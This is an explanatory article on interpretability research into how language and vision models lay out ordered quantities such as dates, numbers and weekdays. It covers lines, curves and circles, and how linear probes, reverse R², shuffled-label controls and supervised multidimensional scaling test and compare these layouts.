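# How neural networks lay out ordered and continuous quantities: testing for lines, curves and low-dimensional subspaces

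## What does it mean for values to lie on a line, a curve or in a subspace?

Language models and other neural networks handle many ordered quantities, such as numbers, dates, temperatures and positions in a line of text. Inside the network, each value corresponds to a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The points for successive values may follow a straight line, bend along a curve, close into a loop, or lie in a subspace of only a few dimensions without any visible order. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have methods for testing which of these layouts a network has learned and whether the network uses it in its computations.

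### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one vector (a list of numbers) into another. The vector at one layer and one position in the input is called an activation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words, parts of words, sometimes single digits) and keep a separate running vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any layer, it is the sum of a learned vector for the token and the outputs of all the layers so far. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

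A layout therefore belongs to a particular layer and token position. Numbers may lie on a curve at the tokens where they appear and have a different layout ten layers later, at the end of the sentence. Individual coordinates mean little because, as Elhage and colleagues explain, rotating the whole residual stream and the weights that interact with it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So there is no particular reason to expect temperature to lie along a single coordinate. Rotation preserves distances, angles and straightness, so it makes sense to measure these instead.

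### Ordinal, continuous and cyclic variables

Shirt sizes are ordinal. Medium comes between small and large, but we can't say whether the step from small to medium equals the one from medium to large. Temperature is continuous. It varies smoothly, and 20 and 21 degrees differ by as much as 30 and 31. The days of the week are cyclic, since Monday follows Sunday.

These differences matter when someone calls a layout "evenly spaced", because even spacing presupposes a distance between values. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) makes the distance part of the definition of a variable. It uses |x − y| for years and the smaller of |x − y| and 365 − |x − y| for dates within a year, which puts 26 December and 5 January ten days apart. Some quantities have more than one reasonable distance. For example, 10 and 20 are as far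 apart as 90 and 100 by difference, but much further apart by ratio.

### The basic tools

A single activation mixes the variable of interest with everything else the model holds about the text. Researchers isolate the variable by averaging. The centroid of a value v is the mean activation over all n inputs that share it:

c(v) = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, compute centroids for bracket depth, code indentation, table position and the size of numbers in three open-weight models. They warn that even when the centroids trace a tidy shape, individual activations may not lie near it. For example, the activations for one value could form two separate clumps, with the centroid in the empty space between them.

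Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors regardless of their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). It depends on where the origin is, so subtracting the overall mean from the vectors can change it a lot.

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean from a set of points, then finds the direction of greatest variance (the first principal component, or PC1), the perpendicular direction of greatest remaining variance (PC2), and so on. Points can have a large share of their variance on PC1 without lying on a line. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, Bassi and Tomar find over 90% of the variance among bracket-depth centroids on PC1 in the middle and late layers. At layer 8, however, the centroids for depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same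 direction and only depth 0 stands apart, so some of that 90% is probably just the difference between having no open brackets and having any.

PCA works without labels; a linear probe needs them. The probe is a linear regression or classifier that someone trains to predict the variable from the activation while the network itself stays fixed. In the regression case the prediction is w·h + b, where w is a direction and b a constant. The usual score is

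R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the true values from their mean).

An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and an R² of 0 means they are no better than guessing the mean every time. On inputs outside the training data, the score can fall below 0, as it did for Bassi and Tomar's number probes in the deeper layers of Gemma-2-9B.

The methods above leave the network untouched, whereas ablation, patching and steering change an activation partway through and let the network continue from there. Let P be the projection onto a chosen direction or subspace, so that Ph is the part of the activation h inside it. Ablation removes that part, giving h′ = h − Ph, which is how *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) defines it at full strength. Patching replaces it with the corresponding part from another input, giving h′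 = h − Ph + Ph_source. The inserted part at least comes from a real activation, whereas what remains after ablation may be unlike anything the network produces. Steering moves h in a direction, or along a path, that the experimenter chooses.

### The candidate layouts

We can use centroids to define the layouts exactly. In the table, a is a fixed point and the u's are fixed, mutually perpendicular directions.

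| Layout | Centroid of the value v | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced line | a + v·u | 1 |
| Unevenly spaced line | a + f(v)·u, where f always increases, such as log v | 1 |
| Curve | a + f₁(v)·u₁ + … + fₖ(v)·uₖ, where the f's vary smoothly and no two values share a point | k, at least 2 |
| Closed loop | the same, but back at its start after a full period | k, at least 2 |
| Subspace without orderly shape | points in k dimensions whose positions do not follow the order of v | k |

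On a logarithmic line, the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. The line is still straight, but uneven spacing is easy to mistake for bending.

A curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a single coordinate (the distance along the curve) locates any point on it. Its extrinsic dimension k is the number of dimensions needed to contain it. A flat ring needs two dimensions and a warped ring needs three or more, but a single angle locates any point on either. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) makes the same distinction for brain recordings and calls k the "embedding dimension". *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) reports a curve in a language model for the number of characters in the current line of text. Modell and colleagues used a sparse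 autoencoder (a model trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions) to pick out the part of the activations that concerns years in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and found a curve for the years 1900 to 1999. The curve needs at least three dimensions, but the positions of the years along it match their true order with a rank correlation above 0.99.

The simplest loop is a circle, where f₁ is the cosine and f₂ the sine of an angle that completes one turn per period. If the seven days of the week sit at equal angles on a perfect circle, a linear probe trained to predict the day number from 1 to 7 reaches an R² of only about 0.66, because days 7 and 1 are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the scale. Training the probe to predict the sine and cosine of the angle instead avoids this problem.

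Values can lie in a subspace without being arranged in order. For example, if each of five values has its own axis and its centroid lies one unit along it, all the centroids are equally far apart, so 1 is no closer to 2 than to 5. A linear probe with weights 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on the five axes still reads off the value exactly, with an R² of 1. The number of dimensions also matters, because any seven centroids fit into a six-dimensional subspace, whatever the network has learned. Saying that the days of the week lie in a subspace is therefore informative only if the subspace has considerably fewer than six dimensions.

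### Five values on a half circle

Now suppose the values 1 to 5 lie at equally spaced angles along the upper half of a circle of radius 1. Their horizontal coordinates are −1, −0.707, 0, 0.707 and 1. Their vertical coordinates are 0, 0.707, 1, 0.707 and 0.

By symmetry, PC1 is the horizontal direction. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 3 horizontally and about 0.83 vertically, so PC1 holds 3/3.83, or about 78%, of the variance. The values fall in the correct order along it. The best linear probe uses only the horizontal coordinate, which it multiplies by 1.80 before adding 3. Its predictions are 1.20, 1.72, 3.00, 4.28 and 4.80. Their squared errors add up to 0.229, and the squared deviations of the true values from their mean add up to 10, so R² is about 0.977.

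The probe's errors come entirely from the shape of the arc, since the points have no noise, but the score of 0.977 alone would suggest a straight line with a little noise. Points on a straight line with the same horizontal coordinates would produce exactly the same score, so the probe cannot distinguish an arc from a line whose points are closer together near the ends. The distances between points can, because on a line the path through the points is as long as the straight distance from the first to the last. Neighbouring points on the arc are all 0.765 apart, so the path is 3.06 long, while the straight distance is only 2.

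PCA gives a better hint than the probe, but the result depends on the variance threshold chosen. Jazayeri and Ostojic mention 80% of the variance as a common threshold for counting dimensions. The half circle counts as two-dimensional at that threshold, but would count as one-dimensional at 75%.

The vertical coordinate that the probe discards encodes how close a value is to the middle of the range, since it is highest for the value 3 and lowest for 1 and 5. A later layer could use it to pick out middle values with a single linear operation and a threshold, which would be impossible if the values lay on a straight line.

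### Readable, arranged, used

The half circle helps separate three claims that papers on this subject often conflate. A value is readable if a probe can recover it. The values are arranged in some shape if their activations follow that shape better than the alternatives. The shape is used if the network's own computation depends on it. The five values are readable and arranged in an arc, but we can't tell from the points alone whether a network uses the arc.

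In *Use and usability*, a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) similarly separate internal states that carry information, states that carry it in a usable format, and states that affect behaviour. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate claims about linearity into those about how a representation forms and those about how it is used. They also insist that any such claim name its model, layer, variable and data, because the result can depend on them. For example, probes on a network trained on moves of the board game Othello were 62–75% accurate when the labels were "black" and "white", and 99% accurate when the labels were "mine" and "yours".

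In practice, a probe can read a quantity from a model even when the quantity's values have no orderly arrangement. Bassi and Tomar labelled numbers in web text by order of magnitude. The best probe in each model reached a moderate R² of between 0.54 and 0.69 on new text, so the information is clearly there. However, it took four or five principal components to cover 90% of the centroids' variance, and the centroids showed no clear progression along them.

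A model can also arrange values along a curve without making full use of that curve. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, found that numbers lie on a curve inside Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, but the model mostly compares them along straight directions. Even a very accurate probe can find a different direction from the one the model uses. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a probe with an R² of 0.981 on a tiny network that tracks the largest number so far. The probe's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.216, an angle of about 78 degrees, with the direction that governs the comparison.

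Evidence that a network uses this information has to come from the network's output. Bassi and Tomar patched the top three centroid directions and measured the accuracy of a probe, which collapsed. They say that this locates the information without testing whether the model's behaviour depends on it.

### Lines or manifolds: two expectations

Many researchers approach these measurements with the linear representation hypothesis in mind, the idea that networks represent features (properties of the input) as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues trace the phrase to a 1976 cognitive science paper about whether people encode numerical samples along an imaginary number line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) split the modern version into two claims: that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, and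 that an activation is the sum of a small number of these representations. For an ordered quantity, this suggests that larger values lie further along the same direction.

The later view treats features as manifolds, a general term for smooth shapes such as curves and surfaces. Modell and colleagues write an activation as a sum of terms, each a strength times a direction. The older hypothesis holds each feature's direction constant, but in their version the direction changes with the feature's value. For a date, the strength encodes whether one is present and the direction encodes which date it is. If values and directions correspond one to one and continuously, a variable on an interval must produce a curve and a cyclic variable must produce a loop. One proposed cause of these curved shapes is the statistics of language. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*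 (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circle of months and the curve of years to those statistics.

How much the two views conflict depends on what "linear" means. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, place curved shapes outside the linear representation hypothesis. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), argues that the usual wording conflates being one-dimensional with being linear in the mathematical sense. Features that are linear in the mathematical sense combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Olah cares mainly about this second property, and a circle can have it. The weekday and month circles that Engels and colleagues found are evidence against the claim that every feature lies on a line, but not against the claim that features combine by addition. Engels and colleagues accept that their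 circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a small linear subspace.

A researcher who expects a line may keep only PC1 and dismiss the rest as noise, but Olah warns that the apparent noise may be essential to the geometry. Expecting a manifold can instead lead someone to draw a smooth curve through a few centroids and assume that the stretches between them are meaningful. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested that assumption for the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They looked for inputs whose activations fell between the days, trying clock times, sentences that left the day uncertain, and about 33,000 excerpts of ordinary web text. The activations stayed in seven clusters, with almost nothing in between.

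## What does a successful linear probe show about the layout?

The best-known linear probes for ordered quantities read places and dates out of Llama-2, a family of open-weight language models from Meta. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected six sets of names with known coordinates or dates, ran each name through the model and saved the residual stream at the name's last token. They then fitted a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It chooses the weights W that minimise

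‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where A holds the activations (one row per name), Y holds the true coordinates or dates, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They also trained a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units, on the same activations. The scores below are for the largest model, Llama-2-70B, on names outside the training data.

| Names | Number | Linear probe R² | Nonlinear probe R² |
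|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures, by year of death | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books, by release date | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines, by date | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Gurnee and Tegmark found that a nonlinear probe barely improved on a linear one. They took this as strong evidence that the model represents space and time linearly, "or at the very least" that a linear probe can decode them. The weaker claim, about decoding, has held up better.

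### Countries without a map

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised the main objection, that the map may be in the probe's weights rather than in the model. Suppose the model has one direction for each country and no information about where the countries lie. A probe could still score highly by giving each direction a weight equal to the country's latitude, which would place every city at the centre of its country.

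Gurnee and Tegmark tested how well their probes generalize by leaving whole countries, centuries or other blocks out of the training data. For each name, they measured the share of other names whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when they held out countries, and from 0.262 to 0.433 when they held out New York boroughs. For historical figures it hardly changed (0.115 to 0.119). The probe put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a real map, and said that a hierarchy of membership features that does not follow national borders could produce the same result.

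Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the probes for world places and years of death on static word vectors. A static vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, computed from the words that tend to occur near it. Each name gets the average of its words' vectors, without any network processing it. These vectors still reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Llama-2 does considerably better, but Barenholtz found that its advantage comes mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within countries and centuries, every representation ordered the names poorly.

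A probe can get a high R² from coarse information alone. If deaths fell evenly across the 3,000 years in the dataset, a probe that knew only the century would score about 0.999. The high scores are therefore compatible with clumps of activations, one per century or country, in almost any arrangement. Llama-2 may still have a map or a timeline, but this kind of score can't show whether it does.

A linear probe can succeed even when the layout is smooth but not a straight line. A probe for the number of characters in a line of text reaches an R² of 0.985 even though the representations of the counts lie on a curve. Karkada and colleagues show that coordinates can be linearly decoded from embeddings that vary as waves.

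### Enough random features make almost anything readable

A linear probe can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) bases its argument on random features, which are units that each compute a nonlinear function of the input with randomly chosen weights.

Take a quantity that varies smoothly with the input. Under fairly mild conditions it equals a weighted average over all the random units one could possibly draw. A network with d units contains a sample of them, and a probe can take the same weighted average over that sample. As with any sample average, the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d. For k quantities it is at most

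k K² R² / d

where K is the largest output a unit can give and R (unrelated to R²) measures how hard the quantities are to build from such units. With enough units, the error becomes as small as one likes.

Kutluozen and colleagues therefore distinguish two cases in which a probe succeeds. In what they call a linear world model, most of the variance in the activations follows the quantities of interest. In the other, the quantities are readable along a few directions of a much larger curved structure, and most of the variance is unrelated to them. The ordinary ("forward") R² can be near 1 in both cases, so they propose three further tests.

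**Reverse predictivity** turns the regression around and predicts the whole activation h from the quantities z:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖h − Wz − μ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here W and μ are the best-fitting weights and constant, h̄ is the mean activation and E is the average over inputs. Suppose one coordinate of the activation equals z exactly and 99 others vary just as much but are unrelated to it. The forward R² is 1, since the probe can give the other 99 zero weight, but the reverse R² is 1/100. Because r quantities can't account for more variance than the top r principal components do, Kutluozen and colleagues also report the reverse R² as a fraction of that maximum.

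**Spectral concentration** measures whether the quantities dominate the leading principal components. It rescales the top r components to equal variance and averages the fraction of each one that is linear in z.

**Transfer** means training the probe under one condition and testing it under another, such as a different drawing style.

To check the tests on a case with a known answer, they drew two random quantities, turned them into 256 random cosine waves and fed the waves to a small network. In untrained networks, forward R² rose towards 1 by a width of about 100 units, while reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. They then trained the same architecture to report the two quantities. At a width of 1,024, reverse R² was 0.78, or 0.99 when training included a penalty on large weights, and forward R² was 1.000 in both cases. The penalty probably raises reverse R² because reading a quantity from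 a low-variance direction takes large weights, so the network learns to give the quantity more variance.

The other two tests separated the networks less reliably. At a width of 1,024, the untrained network's spectral concentration had risen to 0.71. A probe trained on its activations near the centre of the data reached an R² of 0.89 when tested further out.

### Pretrained vision models fall in between

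Kutluozen and colleagues drew cartoon scenes with four people and two animals, 10,000 in an underwater style and 10,000 in a Western style. They probed DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer from Meta, for the 12 position coordinates of the six figures. The forward R² was 0.88, which many papers would report as a linear representation of position. A tuned probe on an untrained copy of the model reached 0.66.

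The reverse scores were 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the untrained copy. In the underwater scenes, the trained model reached 35% of its ceiling and the untrained copy 5%. Training had added structure that follows position, but most of the variance still came from other factors. Moving the probe from one drawing style to the other reduced the correlation between predicted and true positions from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained copy.

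All six vision transformers tested on these scenes had a higher reverse R² than their untrained copies. Within the DINOv3 family, however, forward R² rose from 0.855 in the smallest model to 0.914 in the largest, while reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169. On two standard image benchmarks, the trained model was easier to probe than its untrained copy but had a lower reverse R². So a better probe score doesn't imply that the quantity takes up more of the representation.

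Kutluozen and colleagues warn that a quantity encoded faithfully along a curve also gets a low reverse score. A low score therefore does not imply disorder. The half circle of five values from the previous section has a forward R² of 0.977 and a reverse R² of 0.76. The ceiling for the reverse R² is 0.78, the share of variance on PC1, so the score as a fraction of the ceiling is 0.977 again and does not reveal the bend. Seven weekdays on a perfect circle, numbered 1 to 7, have a reverse R² of only 0.33. This rises to 1 if we describe each day by the sine and cosine of its angle instead.

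In a language model, dates may account for only a tiny part of the variation in activations, in which case even a perfect line of dates would have a reverse score close to 0. Computing the score on centroids would average out much of the other variation. Kutluozen and colleagues expect their tests to carry over to language models, but they ran them only on vision models.

### Order without spacing

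A probe's success with one set of labels may say little about those particular labels. Partial least squares (PLS), a relative of linear regression, is a useful case. For a single label y, its first direction is

w ∝ Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(hᵢ − h̄)

which is the direction along which activation and label have the largest covariance. PLS then removes what this direction accounts for, finds another in the same way, and finally predicts the label from the few directions it has found. PCA looks only for variance, and ordinary regression only for predictive accuracy. PLS favours directions that have both.

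Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used PLS to study how models represent which entity and relation each item in a story belongs to. Each story introduces three entities and four relations. For example, in "The boot is manufactured in Mexico and designed in Jordan", Mexico belongs to entity 1 and relation 1, and Jordan to entity 1 and relation 2. PLS predicted the entity and relation indices almost perfectly from a handful of directions at layer 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The activations formed a rough grid when projected onto the top two directions.

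Dai and colleagues then replaced the indices 1, 2, 3, 4 with other increasing sequences and refitted PLS. It predicted all of them well, though it scored slightly higher on the original integers. They concluded that the model encodes the order of the indices rather than their exact values. The table shows how well a linear probe could predict each sequence if the four centroids lay evenly spaced on a straight line. The last row is a scrambled sequence that Dai and colleagues did not test.

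| Labels for the four values | Best R² on an evenly spaced line |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 9, 27 | 0.84 |
| 1, 4.64, 21.54, 100 | 0.76 |
| 1, 5, 30, 100 | 0.82 |
| 3, 1, 4, 2 | 0 |

A linear probe that fits the labels 1, 3, 9, 27 nearly as well as 1, 2, 3, 4 must be using directions beyond a single evenly spaced line. The extra directions let it stretch some steps between values and shrink others, so a good fit to 1, 2, 3, 4 doesn't show that the steps are equal.

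The fits support order, especially alongside the grid. But four centroids span up to three dimensions, and if they span all three, a linear probe can fit any four labels exactly, including the scrambled sequence 3, 1, 4, 2. The evidence for order would be much stronger if linear probes scored high on the increasing sequences and low on the scrambled one.

### A dozen values in thousands of dimensions

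The same problem affects longer lists of values. If n centroids span n − 1 dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labels on them. The centroids of the twelve months nearly always meet this condition in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so the probe will reach an R² of 1 whether the months are numbered in calendar, alphabetical or random order.

Reducing the activations to p principal components before fitting the probe limits overfitting but doesn't eliminate it. Even if the components are pure noise, the expected R² on the n data points used for fitting is p/(n − 1). For the twelve months, that is 0.27 with three components and 0.55 with six. In Karkada and colleagues' probes for historical years, the training error falls to zero and the error on held-out years peaks when the number of components reaches the number of years in the training data.

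Collecting more sentences doesn't solve this, because ten thousand sentences about months still contain only twelve months. With a random split, every month appears in both the training and test data, so a probe that has only learned to recognise each month will pass.

The remedy is to hold out all inputs with a given value, train the probe on the rest and predict the missing value, then repeat this for every value and compute a single R² from all the predictions. The same principle applies to any data that come in groups. For instance, *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of robot-control models, splits its data by whole episodes because splitting by single video frames would put near-duplicates on both sides.

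Here is how three layouts of the values 1 to 5 fare:

| Layout | R² with all values in training | R² on held-out values |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced line | 1 | 1 |
| Half circle | 0.977 | 0.74 |
| Each value on its own axis | 1 | −0.56 |

When each value has its own axis, the probe learns nothing about the missing value's axis. It therefore predicts the mean of the other four values, which is less accurate than predicting the overall mean.

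On the half circle, the result depends on which value is missing. If it is 3, the probe interpolates between neighbours on both sides and predicts 3.00. If it is 5, the probe has to extrapolate beyond the values it was trained on, and it predicts 3.96, the same as for 4, because the arc has begun to turn back relative to the probe's direction.

Extrapolation is therefore the harder test of a straight line and should be scored separately from interpolation. But a probe can fail to extrapolate even when the points lie on a straight line. If their spacing is logarithmic, a probe trained on small numbers will underestimate large ones. Scores can also be very negative. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* records anything below −1 as −1, and Kutluozen and colleagues saw an R² of −58.8 when they moved a probe between drawing styles without recalibrating it.

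### Shuffled labels

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much of a probe's score comes from its own capacity to learn. A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can do well only by memorising these labels, so its control score shows how much it can memorise. The informative number is the gap between the real score and the control score.

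For an ordered variable, this control means shuffling the labels between values, so every March might become 9 and every April 2. A much weaker control shuffles the labels between individual inputs, so one March becomes 9 and the next becomes 4. This breaks the link between months and labels, so a probe that only recognises months will fail on it, and its score on the real labels will look impressive by comparison.

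Repeating the shuffle many times gives a significance test, but the test needs enough values. Four values have only 24 possible orders. For evenly spaced labels, the true order and its reverse always get the same score, so the p-value can't fall below 2/24, or about 8%. With five values, it can fall to 2/120, or about 1.7%.

Beating the shuffled labels still doesn't show that the values lie on a line. Values on an arc would also pass this test, as would values spaced unevenly along a line. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about statistical tests of linear representation in general. Rejecting a particular null hypothesis does not establish that linear directions structure the space.

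### Nonlinear probes

If a nonlinear probe does only slightly better than a linear one, the linear probe already predicts the value well, but the layout may still be curved. Gurnee and Tegmark treated such a small advantage as evidence of linearity. On the half circle, however, a nonlinear probe could improve R² only from 0.977 to 1, and the gain could be even smaller on a curve that bends through more dimensions.

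Flexible probes also make it harder to tell whether a result reflects what the network learned or what the probe learned. Lee and Kondor (2026) propose a principled limit on probe flexibility in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. They prove that, under standard conditions, two models with identical outputs have final-layer activations that differ only by an invertible affine map (a linear map plus a shift). A fair family of probes should therefore work equally well before and after any such map. If the family must also have a finite number of adjustable coefficients, they show that the only candidates are polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are degree 1. A full quadratic probe (degree 2) on 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million coefficients, so in practice it needs further restrictions.

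Nonlinear probes can be especially misleading after researchers have tried to remove a variable from the activations. In *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, Steier (2026) studied what networks that predict molecular properties encode beyond a molecule's composition, meaning which elements it contains and in what proportions. Steier used linear regression to predict the activations from composition, then subtracted the predictions from the activations. Steier fitted the regression only on the training part of each data split to avoid leaking information.

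To check the subtraction, Steier probed the remaining activations for average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. Ridge regression scored about 0, as expected. Gradient-boosted trees, an ensemble of decision trees in which each corrects the errors of the previous ones, scored between 0.68 and 0.95. The subtraction had removed only the part of the activations that is linear in composition, and the trees recovered atomic mass from the nonlinear remainder. Steier recommends using linear probes on such remainders. The trees' score shows that the information was still there, but it doesn't measure how much of it a linear readout could recover.

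The same happens with the half circle. Subtracting the best linear prediction from each of its five points changes the horizontal coordinates to 0.083, −0.166, 0, 0.166 and −0.083 and leaves the heights unchanged. The best linear probe on the resulting points has an R² of 0, but a nonlinear probe can still identify every value exactly because the five points are all different. If the points had been evenly spaced on a line, the subtraction would have moved them all to the same place, and no probe could have told them apart.

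## How can a line, an arc and a circle be compared on the same activations?

A linear probe reaches an R² of 0.977 on five values along a half circle, a score much like that of a slightly noisy line. To tell an arc from a line, we can choose candidate shapes in advance, fit each one to the same activations and compare the fits. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, because the usual ways of reducing activations to a few dimensions each favour some shapes over others.

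### What PCA, LDA and PLS miss

PCA of the centroids keeps the directions along which they vary most. It can reveal a shape that nobody expected, but it misses structure with little variance. The height of the half circle accounts for 22% of the variance. If the arc were a fifth as high, its height would account for about 1%, and most researchers would discard it as noise.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) looks for directions that separate the values cleanly. It maximises

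(wᵀS_B w) / (wᵀS_W w)

where S_B is the covariance of the centroids and S_W is the covariance of the activations around their own centroids. LDA can find a direction with little variance if the scatter along it is small too. But it treats the values as unordered categories, so swapping the labels "Monday" and "Thursday" throughout the data would leave its directions unchanged.

PLS uses the order because it chooses directions that covary with a numerical label. On the half circle, the first direction is horizontal. Height has no covariance with the part of the label that this direction leaves unexplained, so PLS misses it and the arc comes out as a line. PLS could recover a circle if the labels were the sine and cosine of an angle, but the researcher would then be choosing the shape in advance.

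### Fitting a shape chosen in advance

Supervised multidimensional scaling (SMDS), from Tiblias and colleagues, makes that choice explicit and repeats it for several shapes. SMDS defines each shape by the distances the shape implies between labels. In the table, the labels run from 0 to 1, δ is the absolute difference between two labels, and ℓ is the absolute difference between their logarithms.

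| Shape | Ideal distance between two labels |
|---|---|
| Line | δ |
| Logarithmic line | ℓ |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) |
| Logarithmic semicircle | 2 sin(πℓ/2) |
| Circle | 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)) |
| Discrete circle | min(δ, M + 1 − δ), where M is the largest label |
| Clusters | 0 for equal labels, 1 otherwise |

The sine formulas give the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1. SMDS then looks for a linear map W that takes the activations x to a few dimensions (three in most of the experiments) and reproduces the ideal distances d. The loss is

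L = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

summed over all pairs of inputs. Minimising it directly is expensive, so Tiblias and colleagues take a shortcut. They first use classical multidimensional scaling, a standard technique that turns a table of distances into a set of points. They then fit a ridge regression from the activations to those points. In effect, SMDS is a linear probe whose target is a shape instead of a number.

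The score is the stress on inputs that the fit has not seen:

S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − d(yᵢ, yⱼ))² / Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²

A stress of 0 means that every distance matches. Mapping all activations to a single point would give a stress of 1.

Here is how three shapes fare on the half circle, when fitted to and scored on all five points:

| Shape | Stress |
|---|---|
| Semicircle | 0 |
| Line | 0.023 |
| Circle | 0.17 |

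The circle fits worst because it requires the values 1 and 5 to be in the same place. The line's stress equals 1 − R², as it always does when a least-squares fit keeps the values in order. For straight lines, stress therefore contains the same information as the probe score, but SMDS also lets us compare the line with other shapes.

The gap between 0 and 0.023 is small. Suppose each coordinate has noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, a fifth of the distance between neighbouring points. The semicircle then has a stress of about 0.02, even though it is the correct shape. Noise also raises the stress of the line, so enough data would still separate the two shapes, but no fixed stress threshold can identify an arc.

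### Dates, durations and times of day

Tiblias and colleagues wrote prompts about three people. For example, one prompt gives the date on which each person took a bus, then ends with "The first person that took a bus was". Each prompt's label is the date, duration or time that belongs to the correct answer. Using only prompts that the model answered correctly, they fitted every shape at every layer of eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

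The circle was the best shape for dates in seven of the eight models, and the discrete circle was best in the eighth. The logarithmic line was best for durations in all eight. For times of day, the circle was best in seven models and the semicircle in one. The next table gives the scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, averaged over 500 random redraws of the data. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher scores are better.

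| Shape | Dates | Durations | Times of day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1.85 | 1.87 | 0.72 |
| Logarithmic line | 1.23 | **2.94** | 0.60 |
| Semicircle | 2.15 | 2.10 | 0.96 |
| Logarithmic semicircle | 1.96 | 2.35 | 0.84 |
| Circle | **2.27** | 1.87 | **1.21** |
| Discrete circle | 2.21 | 1.73 | 1.14 |
| Clusters | 0.46 | 1.16 | 0.89 |

The logarithmic line is clearly the best fit for durations. However, the durations in the prompts were roughly logarithmically spaced, from one day to four years, and Tiblias and colleagues say that the compression could be an artefact of this spacing. For dates, the circle has a stress of about 0.10 and the semicircle about 0.12 (taking the logarithms as natural). The scores are close even though only the circle places 31 December next to 1 January. Times of day fit every shape poorly. The circle was clear at the token for the time itself, but not at the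 end of the prompt, perhaps because these prompts contain a second time ("It is now 19:37") that interferes.

Tiblias and colleagues warn that rival scores often lie this close together, so they added significance tests. The Friedman test ranks the shapes within each run and checks whether their average ranks differ more than random rankings would. The Nemenyi test then compares pairs of shapes. Two shapes count as different if their average ranks differ by more than

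q √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

where k is the number of shapes, N is the number of runs, and q is about 2.95 for seven shapes at the 5% level. With 50 runs the threshold is about 1.3 ranks; with 500 it is 0.4. In 50 runs of cross-validation, the winner was usually indistinguishable from the shapes ranked second to fourth. With 500 redraws, a single winner emerged on every task but one.

I would interpret the second result cautiously, because resampling the same data more times lowers the threshold without adding evidence. The result shows that the ranking is stable on this dataset, but the margin between the circle and the semicircle is still as small as before.

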